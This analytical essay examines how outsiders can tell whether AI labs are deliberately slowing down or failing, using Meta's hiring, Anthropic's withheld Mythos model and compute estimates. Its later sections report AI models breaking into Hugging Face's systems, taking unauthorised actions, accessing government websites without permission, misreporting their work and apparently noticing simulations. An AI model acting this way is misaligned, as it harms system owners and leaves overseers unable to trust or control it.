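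Meta's capital spending is weak evidence that it was recovering from a failure, because companies with nothing to repair were increasing their spending just as fast. Meta spent $72.2 billion in 2025, according to Prior (2026), in *Meta (NASDAQ*. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and that by October it expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. It also quotes forecasts by Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, who put Meta's 2026 total at about $140 billion and the technology industry's at $790 billion, up from $404 billion in 2025. By these forecasts, Meta's spending would rise to 1.94 times its 2025 level and the industry's to 1.96 times, leaving Meta's share at about 18% in both years.

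Meta also has other uses for the chips. KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) quotes an analyst who thought Meta's use of AI in its advertising products was already paying off. Even if Zuckerberg had quietly given up on leading the field, Meta could still have built many of the same data centres for its advertising business.

We would expect senior researchers to leave whether a lab is deliberately holding back or failing, so it is more useful to know whether the lab replaces them, and with whom. Meta put a newcomer in charge and was still recruiting well-known researchers more than a year later.

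Meta's case illustrates this test but cannot validate it, because anyone who already knows that Meta failed can interpret nearly everything it did afterwards as an attempt to recover. In May 2026 Meta laid off about a tenth of its staff, and an analyst who believed it was holding back would have cited the layoffs as evidence of a slowdown. To validate the test, an analyst would have to judge why each of several labs fell behind before learning the actual reasons.

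The test also shows whether a lab wants to catch up now, not why it fell behind. Someone who started watching Google in early 2023, when it was hurrying to release a rival to ChatGPT, might have concluded that it had never known how to build a chatbot. The test therefore works best on the months after a lab has fallen behind but before any event that might have changed its leaders' minds.

### What job postings and profiles record

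Outsiders track hiring mostly through job postings and profiles on sites such as LinkedIn, where people say where they work.

Job postings are a weak measure of hiring. A company can hire twenty people through one posting, or leave it up for months with no intention of hiring anyone. The people who matter most to fixing a lab's problems may never see a posting, because the lab approaches them directly. Counting Meta's postings would not have revealed that the researcher Luke Metz joined its lab in August 2026. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) confirmed the move through a source familiar with it.

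Profiles capture such moves better, but only if people keep them up to date. Metz had rejoined OpenAI earlier the same year after a spell at another lab, Thinking Machines. Someone with a similar history who updated a profile once a year might never list the return to OpenAI. Job titles are another weakness, because several labs call most of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff". That title could belong to someone who trains larger models, tests them for dangerous abilities, or builds features for customers. An analyst who wants to measure capability work has to separate these people and often can't.

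News reports name individuals and sometimes explain what they do, but journalists write mainly about famous researchers. A lab that lost one famous researcher and hired fifty capable engineers could easily appear to be shrinking.

All this evidence also arrives late, and the delay varies. Andrew Tulloch, a senior researcher, left Meta in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta had successfully launched Muse, its new family of models and its AI assistant. An outsider who looked for the cause in that month's news would have missed it.

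Accounts also lag behind hiring decisions. Suppose a lab hires a researcher on 1 October 2025 for $4 million a year. That person adds $1 million to its costs in 2025 and $4 million in 2026, so its pay bill would grow in 2026 even if it hired nobody else. Meta gave this reason for part of the cost increase it expected in 2026. Even enormous offers to a few dozen researchers would also be hard to detect in Meta's total expenses, which it forecast in October 2025 at $116 billion to $118 billion for the year (Meta, 2025).

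Even so, hiring can give an early warning. Meta's recruitment drive was public in the summer of 2025, well over half a year before Muse Spark and more than a year before Muse Wonder. Anyone following it could have predicted a serious attempt to catch up while there was still no sign of one in Meta's released models.

### Seven thousand transfers without a job posting

In May 2026, hiring data would have been misleading. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation by Katie Paul, describes a plan that Zuckerberg and his senior executives made that January. Under Project OT, short for "Organisation Transformation", AI agents would take over much of the staff's daily work. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, in one wave of layoffs in May and another in November, and the company would also close open positions.

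Zuckerberg called off planning for the second wave on the night of 19 May. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta cut about 8,000 jobs the next day, roughly 10% of its workforce, and moved 7,000 people into AI roles the same week. An outsider tracking job postings and employee profiles would have seen fewer postings and a workforce about a tenth smaller, even though Meta had just assigned about one in ten of its remaining employees to AI.

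It's unclear how much those transfers added to capability work. Gergely reports that 20% to 30% of the engineers on infrastructure and product teams went to label data for training models. Labeling counts as capability work, but an experienced engineer doing it may contribute much less than a researcher. Executives later let some of the engineers return to their old teams, so even an accurate count from May would have been out of date by the autumn. Labs can move people out of capability work just as quietly. Anthropic didn't have to change any job postings when it transferred more than 100 technical staff in 2026.

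Reorganisations are noisy evidence for the same reason. By June at least 11 units at Meta had adopted "pods" of three to five people, as part of an approach that removed layers of middle managers. That September, the company was asking some engineers in a key AI division whether they wanted to lead teams again (Tronco, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*). Neither change reveals much about whether Meta was speeding up its research. Putting Wang in charge of a new division is better evidence, because it changed who was responsible for the work that had failed.

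A lab's attempts to recover can also drive people away. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of the Reuters investigation, reports that the share of favourable answers in Meta's staff survey fell from 74% to 55%. Gergely describes a wave of resignations after the layoffs and forced transfers. An outsider might have blamed those departures on Llama 4 or a loss of ambition, when many of those leaving were reacting to how Meta had treated them.

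The investigation used scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and interviews with more than 20 people. In March Meta had dismissed an earlier Reuters report of large layoffs as "speculative", but in August it confirmed that Project OT existed. Reuters still could not determine why Zuckerberg had cancelled the second wave. Employees were in revolt, the agents were disappointing, and investors were asking what the spending had achieved, and any of these could have been enough. Outsiders working from job postings have little chance of establishing the motive for a decision like this when reporters with that much material could not.

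### Labs that the test would misjudge

Meta could afford to try to catch up. Its revenue was $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it could keep building even though its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, had fallen to minus $2.1 billion. A smaller lab whose model fails may also lose its investors, and then it can't hire even if its leaders want to catch up. A shortage of computing power can also prevent hiring, because new researchers are of little use without chips.

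The invented figures used earlier show how much this matters. Suppose again that the odds of restraint are 1 to 9, and that 60% of labs that hold back do no repair hiring. Rich labs can afford repair hiring, so perhaps only 5% of those that have failed do none. Among failed labs that are short of money, the figure might be 60%.

| What outsiders see | Likelihood ratio | Probability of restraint |
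|---|---|---|
| A rich lab does no repair hiring | 12 | 57% |
| A poor lab does no repair hiring | 1 | 10% |
| A rich lab does repair hiring | 0.42 | about 4% |

The test is most useful when a rich lab falls behind and does nothing about it. If the lab hires people to fix the problem, the probability of deliberate restraint changes much less, because failure was already the likely explanation. Meta tried to fix its shortfall, so its case is less informative.

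A lab that holds back can also look like one that is fixing a problem. Suppose its leaders cut the budget for training larger models and hire 500 people to sell the existing ones and build products around them. Job postings and pay rise, and the lab rents more chips to serve its customers. An analyst can exclude sales jobs from the count, but some engineering jobs support both products and research. An engineer who halves the cost of running a model helps the lab serve more customers and also frees chips it could use for experiments.

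Hiring also becomes less informative as AI systems take over work that new employees would have done. If agents can run experiments, a lab may speed up its research without hiring anyone, and outsiders could mistake the lack of hiring for restraint. Meta's leaders were already planning around this idea in early 2026 with Project OT, although the agents did not meet their hopes. Code changes on Meta's internal platforms rose by 220% in a year, but changes that reached users rose by only 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%.

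In July Zuckerberg told employees that agents had not "accelerated" as fast as he had expected, and predicted improvement within three to six months. If such agents replace much of a research team, outsiders will need to know how many chips a lab gives its agents, and they can't get that from job postings or employee profiles. The amount of code would be a poor substitute for the chip count, as Meta's own figures show.

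### What each sign costs to fake

Either kind of lab could use mimicry to defeat the repair test, but some signs are much cheaper to fake than others.

| Sign | Cost of pretending to repair a failure | Cost of pretending to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, if the lab recruits privately |
| High pay for experts | Large for each person, but a few famous names may be enough | The lab must hide its offers or do without the experts |
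| Senior departures | Hard to stage, because people who leave may talk | Hard to prevent, though bonuses can delay them |
| Reorganisation | Little money, but lost time and goodwill | Little, if the lab can describe the new structure as safety work |
| Capital spending | Billions, unless the lab needs the chips for customers anyway | The lab must give up chips it needs in order to recover |

Job postings deserve the least weight, because a lab can list a hundred jobs in an afternoon and never fill one. Capital spending is the most expensive item, but a lab with fast-growing sales would rent the chips whether or not it was holding back its research, so it spends nothing extra by letting rivals misread the expense.

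Hiring famous researchers for show is difficult because they will expect a team and a large share of the lab's chips. If they don't get them, they will soon realise that nobody at the lab wants a better model, and they can leave and tell a competitor. A recruit who stays for a year and puts their name to a stronger model is therefore much better evidence of a real repair than the announcement that they were hired. But outsiders have to wait a year for that evidence, and by then they can learn most of what they wanted to know from the model itself.

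A failed lab that wants to look restrained can take down its job postings and recruit in private, but if it goes without the experts and chips it needs, it will stay behind. Its safest course is to keep hiring and buying chips as quietly as it can while talking about caution.

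## Claude Mythos Preview: held back for safety or for lack of computing power?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model yet, and declined to sell it to the public. Anthropic published more than 240 pages about the model, so outsiders did not have to guess whether it existed, as they had with the first Claude. But they disagreed about why Anthropic held it back. Anthropic said the model was too good at breaking into computers, while sceptics said the company lacked the chips to run it for everyone.

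### The April decision

*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public first heard of the model in March, after a data leak. Anthropic announced it on 7 April as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, says that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them without human help. Defenders could use that skill to repair software, but attackers could use it to break in. The company wrote that it had decided against a general release "largely due to these capabilities".

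Anthropic's leaders chose to hold the model back, although according to a footnote the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, did not require it. Staff still had access, and had been using an early version since 24 February.

Anthropic offered the model to outsiders only for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. The model had already found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that people had missed for 27 years.

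Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview, but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class to everyone. It said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous answers, which it planned to test on a less risky model. Anthropic therefore stated its condition for a wider release in advance, and did not mention computing power as part of it.

### The case that Anthropic was short of chips

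A larger model generally needs more computing power per token, so a company may finish training one well before it can afford to offer it widely. A commenter on *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a post about the model, argued that this also explains the timing of earlier releases, and that Anthropic could not have offered Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2025 because there were not yet enough suitable Amazon chips to serve it at a reasonable price.

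The analyst Ben Pouladian applied this argument to Mythos on the day of the announcement. In *The Compute Confession* (2026), he called Mythos a model that Anthropic "cannot afford to run" and said the safety explanation was a cover for a shortage of hardware.

The sceptics' best evidence came from Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Next Flagship Claude Mythos Delayed by Compute Intensity*, Smith reports that Anthropic, in leaked text, described the model as too expensive to run at scale and said it had to become "much more efficient" before a general release. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so it is a poor source for the exact wording. But a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing problem in text it has not yet published.

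Anthropic's finances make a shortage of computing power plausible. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he bought computing power cautiously. If the company planned for revenue to grow tenfold in a year and it grew only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt", he said, as quoted in Ma's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (2026). Revenue then grew much faster than planned. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, Amodei said the company had prepared for its computing to grow tenfold in a year, but revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter alone. At that pace, revenue would grow about 80-fold in a year.

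So Anthropic may have finished an unusually expensive model when its existing customers were already using all its chips. If so, describing the model as too dangerous to release would have made the company look better than describing it as too expensive, especially as it was preparing to sell shares.

The US government had similar doubts. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House cited both security and computing power. David Sacks, who advised the president on AI, was among the officials who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its rivals, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

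### Anthropic's reply

Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's answer that "compute is not a constraint". A more specific remark, attributed to Amodei, is that Mythos used a very small fraction of the company's computing power. The original setting of the remark is uncertain. He discussed Mythos on stage in New York on 5 May, days after the dispute with the White House became public, and again in the Bloomberg interview, but neither is a confirmed source of the remark.

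The remark is believable as a description of Project Glasswing. Suppose a chip like the H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, or about $21,900 a year, and Anthropic's prices at least covered the cost of computing. Then $100 million of free usage would take no more than about 4,600 chips for a year, or 14,000 for four months. Epoch AI's central estimate of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.19 million H100s. Using 14,000 chips would take just over 1% of that capacity, or under 2% at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

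But this does not answer Pouladian, who was talking about a general release. A company can have plenty of chips for 120 organisations but far too few for millions of customers. The spokesperson's statement doesn't answer him either, because it was a reply to a question about adding 70 companies. Before the June release Anthropic did extend the programme to about 150 new organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page of announcements about the model. This supports the claim that Anthropic had enough computing power to add those companies, but doesn't show whether it had enough for a general release.

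In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei denied having bought too little computing power "by any reasonable standard". He said that a company with enough demand could always get more, though it "might just take a month or two". He also said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. The loss would have been greatest if the company had spare chips. If paying customers were already using every chip, selling Mythos would mostly have displaced other sales, so withholding it would have cost much less. If the sceptics are right that Anthropic lacked computing power, the decision is therefore weaker evidence that the company will give up money for safety.

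### What each explanation predicted

The two explanations differ in what should have happened next.

| Evidence | If the model was too dangerous | If chips were too scarce | What happened by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | No particular reason for a high price | High, to limit demand | Twice the price of Anthropic's next-best model, but 60% below Mythos Preview |
| Usage limits | Limits on what people may ask | Limits on how much they may ask | Both |
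| New computing contracts | No connection with the release date | Release follows the arrival of new chips | New contracts, but no public record of when the chips arrived |
| Condition for wider release | Working safeguards | More chips or a cheaper model | New safeguards and a lower price, on the same day |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. It also passes on some requests that could help a competitor copy the model, so not all of the safeguards were about public safety. Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic had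 set this condition in April.

Fable 5's price is also consistent with a lack of computing power. The model cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have made the model cheaper to run, as the leaked text said it must, or it may have accepted a smaller profit. Prices alone cannot show which, and Anthropic does not disclose the size of its models.

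Anthropic was still short of chips when it released Fable 5. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for general public* reported that Anthropic included the model in subscriptions only until 22 June and said customers might then have to pay for their usage until capacity expanded. Noqta (2026) reported that the company told customers demand exceeded its available computing power. A Forbes article summarised in PulseAugur's *Anthropic prices Claude Fable 5 at premium, limits sensitive queries* concluded that capacity was now the scarce input.

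This supports Anthropic's account as much as it undermines it. The computing shortage was real, but Anthropic dealt with it in June by rationing the model, and it could have tried the same in April with a high price and tight limits. Sceptics can reply that in April the model was more expensive to run and the shortage perhaps worse, so the limits would have been too tight for customers to accept.

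### The same model under two names

In June, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of the safeguards removed. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the two as otherwise identical. They cost the same, but Anthropic sold Fable 5 to anyone and restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

Fear of misuse can explain that difference, but a shortage of chips cannot, because a Mythos 5 customer would have used about as much computing power as a Fable 5 customer. The comparison resembles the one between drug projects with and without overlap, but it is cleaner because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ only in their safeguards.

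The difference also lasted. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October Anthropic opened its strongest models to more security professionals, but they had to qualify for access.

Anthropic would probably have kept an unprotected Mythos from the public in April even with unlimited chips. If it had had the safeguards but not the chips, its behaviour in June suggests it would have rationed the release and perhaps delayed it somewhat, though this is less certain. In April it had neither, and we can't tell from the release of Fable 5 how much of the wait each shortage would have caused alone, because the safeguards and the lower price came together.

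Competition may also have affected the release date. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 5 May Amodei guessed other American labs were one to three months behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already done almost as well as Mythos in a British government test of a complete cyberattack. Holding Mythos back would therefore soon have protected fewer people and lost Anthropic more sales. Anthropic had also confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week before the release.

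Anthropic alone decided when the safeguards were good enough. Three days after the release, the US government issued the order that led Anthropic to suspend both models. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon reportedly led the White House to shut down*, traces the order to a reported jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon's chief executive had raised with officials. If the report was right, the safeguards were weaker than Anthropic believed. Anthropic's earlier caution could still have been sincere, but the report is a reason to doubt that the release date depended only on when the safeguards were finished.

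*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety. Only nine weeks passed between the announcement and Fable 5, so he was probably counting from about February, when staff began using the model. That early version may not have been ready to sell. How long Anthropic deliberately held the model back therefore depends on when it was finished, which outsiders know only roughly.

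### When a shortage gives way

In July Anthropic abandoned its plan to remove Fable 5 from all subscriptions. From 20 July its more expensive plans included the model at half their usual limits, while subscribers on cheaper plans got a one-time $100 credit. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* attributes the change to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed similarly at a third of the cost.

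Anthropic had said it was adding capacity, and some new chips may have arrived. But if competition caused the change, the earlier limit was partly a choice about how to divide its chips among different uses. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) wondered whether the company would now have to cut back on training. It could have done so without announcing it, and customers would have noticed only that they could use Fable 5 more.

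### What purchases of computing power reveal

Outsiders could have settled the argument over Mythos more easily if they had known how many chips Anthropic had in April and what it was using them for. Several kinds of public evidence help in estimating the number of chips.

| Evidence | What outsiders can learn | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | How fast the supply of chips will grow | Which lab will use them, since cloud companies buy many of the chips and rent them out |
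| Construction records and satellite images | The size of a site and how far the builders have got | Who will use the building, and whether the chips are installed |
| Cloud contracts | How much money or electrical power a lab has committed to | When each part becomes available |
| Securities filings | Totals that executives are legally responsible for | What the chips do |

Analysts have to convert each kind of evidence into a number of chips before they can compare labs. Suppose a lab will spend $10 billion renting chips over a year. At $2.50 an hour, that pays for about 457,000 chips running all year. At $2 it pays for 571,000, and at $3 for 381,000. An analyst may know the spending exactly and still be unsure of the number of chips by tens of percent. With satellite images, the analyst estimates electrical power from the building's size or cooling equipment, then estimates chips from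 the power, with an error at each step.

Epoch AI combines such sources, which catches some of the mistakes, but its estimate for Anthropic could still be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.4. Errors of that size matter even more for measuring growth. If two yearly estimates each had an independent error that large, and the second estimate was twice the first, the true growth could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.3 times. The two estimates probably share some errors, because analysts make many of the same assumptions each year. That would narrow the range, but outsiders would still struggle to notice a lab that grew by 80% instead of 100%.

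### From a contract to a working chip

Amodei's "month or two" and the White House's worry about slow deliveries can both be right. A lab can rent existing chips quickly if it pays enough. A new data centre needs land, electricity and chips that may not exist yet, so its capacity can arrive years after the announcement, as with the Kentucky lease described earlier.

Short rentals are better evidence of how much computing a lab needs now, while long contracts are better evidence of how much its leaders expected to need when they signed. Those expectations can be badly wrong. In November 2026 Amodei was still saying that it was difficult to predict how much computing Anthropic would need, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026). A lab that orders less computing than its rivals may do so because its leaders worry more about bankruptcy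 than about the dangers of AI.

In its securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported. It also attributed the quarter's operating loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. A company that pays extra for chips it can use immediately is probably short of them, so the loss supports the view that capacity was tight in the months after Fable 5's release, though it is much weaker evidence about April.

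The $895 billion rules out the idea that Anthropic expected to stay small, but not that it might slow its research. The pace is also hard to infer from the total, which would be $179 billion a year if spread evenly over five years and about $60 billion a year over fifteen. Even a precise schedule would only show when the chips were due to arrive.

### The split that totals hide

Labs use the same chips to train new models, run experiments, test for safety and serve customers. In the progress model from the opening section, chip purchases therefore measure total resources but not the share used for capability work.

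Anthropic can move chips between these uses fairly easily. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* summarises an interview in which the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, stressed the value of using several types of chip interchangeably. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* quotes Rao as saying that if employees stopped using the company's models, "we could serve billions of dollars more revenue". Anthropic gave up that money because the staff's use of its models sped up research. Outsiders could not have measured this trade-off from the number of chips Anthropic rented.

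Staff use is also hard to classify. When an engineer asks Claude to write code for a training experiment, the chips do the same kind of calculation as when a customer asks it to write code for a shop. An analyst could count staff use as research or as running models, and the two choices might give quite different trends.

A hypothetical lab has one million chips in the first year and two million in the second. The table shows two ways it could use the new chips.

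| Use | First year | Second year, research cut | Second year, research doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 400,000 | 1,400,000 | 800,000 |
| Capability work | 500,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Safety research and other internal work | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

In the middle column, the lab's capacity doubles, but its capability work shrinks by a fifth because the share of capacity going to that work falls from 50% to 20%. When capacity doubles, capability work shrinks whenever its share falls by more than half. Contracts, buildings and electricity use would look the same in both versions of the second year.

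An analyst might try to estimate how many chips the lab uses for capability work by subtracting all other uses from the total, with revenue as a guide to how many chips serve customers. Suppose the analyst knows exactly that customers use 1.4 million chips and other internal work uses 200,000. If the estimate of the total is as uncertain as Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic, the real total could be anywhere from about 1.4 million to 2.9 million. Subtracting 1.6 million leaves between zero and 1.3 million chips for capability work, so the analyst could not tell whether the lab had stopped this work or more than doubled it.

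The method would work much better if the lab disclosed its total number of chips. If the analyst knew the total was two million, but could estimate the number serving customers only to within 25%, the estimate for capability work would range from 50,000 to 750,000 chips. That range would be too wide to show whether this work had shrunk, but it would rule out the possibility that it had doubled.

Without such figures, informed observers can expect opposite things. Willison wondered in July whether serving customers would take chips away from training. Five weeks later, in the podcast interview *Dylan Patel*, the chip industry analyst Patel (2026) discussed a shift towards training instead, as labs come closer to AI that can improve itself. Both could be right about different months. A lab that delays a training run can use the spare chips to serve customers, so every data centre stays full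 and every contract stays in force.

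## The slowdowns OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026

The dispute over Mythos was about a finished model. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also announced that they had slowed their work on new models, which is much harder for outsiders to see. The announcements give rough dates for each slowdown, so researchers can check whether anyone could have detected it from other evidence.

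### Astra in August

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities, has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model can reach it by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploiting them without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It was therefore pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

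OpenAI had also slowed some training for another reason. That summer, during an internal test, several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this later stage of training, a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the pause on 18 August and said the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

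Outsiders had some hints before 7 August. Axios reported that Sam Altman said in late July he had discussed the "need" to slow down. In the week of the announcement, OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes Dalton and a White House official who said OpenAI had told the government it planned to delay the release.

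All these hints came from people who already knew about the slowdown. Outsiders could not have detected it from release dates, because OpenAI had not said when Astra was due. OpenAI later wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release", but outsiders can't work out from this how much earlier than 3 September the model would otherwise have been released.

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI's research for longer than the pause did. Automated monitors now check much of what its strongest models do during training and testing, and OpenAI estimates that they add roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models they watch. The same chips can then do only about 83% as much of that work, which is like losing two months of it a year. The overall effect is smaller because the monitors don't cover all research, and the added computing varies a lot between tasks. Outsiders couldn't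 detect this slowdown from release dates or chip purchases.

Anthropic also slowed some of its training that summer, but did not announce it at the time. It paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Axios reported the pause in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) on 1 September, the day Anthropic disclosed it. By then, Anthropic had resumed most of the training. Starting in April, the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

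Analysts watch Anthropic about as closely as any AI company, yet the pause became public only when Anthropic chose to disclose it. By then, Nolan writes, the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, which gave Anthropic a reason to disclose the pause. That competition makes them less likely to hide a pause but more likely to exaggerate one.

### The Astra model that OpenAI shelved

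OpenAI planned to release a stronger version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had dropped the plan. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One tested whether a model stays within what its user has authorised, and the other tested how it reports what it has done.

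Besides withholding a finished model, OpenAI had again slowed its capability work. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pause followed its disclosure that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission.

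That pause was public before the cancellation, but anyone who judged OpenAI's pace by its releases would have thought it was speeding up. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the company as releasing models "at breakneck speed". OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the same week that it paused training of its most advanced models.

On 17 November, 50 days after confirming the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In OpenAI's own results, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). But early testers complained that it got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing tasks (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

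OpenAI's apparently quick recovery, in fifty days, is weak evidence of restraint because OpenAI controlled the date. It had also said it would build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which would save it from repeating the pretraining. A company that had simply found and fixed a fault could have recovered just as fast.

### When a model fails its safety tests

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers intend. OpenAI tried to make GPT-6.1 Astra both more capable and well aligned, but the model fell short on alignment. By the definitions used here, that was an ordinary failure. OpenAI then declined to sell the model, although it could have, which was deliberate restraint. The case resembles a Californian power plant with a real leak, whose owner still had to decide when to stop running it.

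GPT-6.1 Astra differs from Meta's Behemoth, which was barely better than earlier models. Gangwar reports that Astra was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI was therefore probably giving up something valuable. But customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, so the company may partly have been withdrawing a faulty product, as any business might.

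How much restraint this took depends on whether OpenAI had raised its standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it used to require an alignment score of 70 and now requires 80. If GPT-6.1 Astra scored 75, OpenAI held back a model it would have released a year earlier. If it scored 65, it failed by either standard, and OpenAI's leaders only had to resist making an exception. Jain's statement is consistent with both possibilities. OpenAI had said in August that it now required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, which fits the first, but the model's poor results compared with its predecessor fit the second.

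Outsiders could test only the model OpenAI had released, not the one it shelved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that the released model, GPT-6 Astra, was better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so the institute's results may not conflict with OpenAI's. Still, the institute's report gives reason not to treat OpenAI's bar as a fixed or neutral measure.

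Publicity seems unlikely to be the main reason for the cancellation, though Jackson expected people to call it a stunt. The cancellation came the day before OpenAI's conference for software developers, some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk about safety. OpenAI also had easier ways to advertise a product for handling people's work than announcing that the product was deceptive.

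### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

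*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from the same teams in recent months. The transfers are hard to interpret without knowing how many people remained, since 100 people would be a fifth of a group of 500 but a twentieth of a group of 2,000.

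This was a partial slowdown, as smaller-scale research continued. Amodei still thought that stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research.

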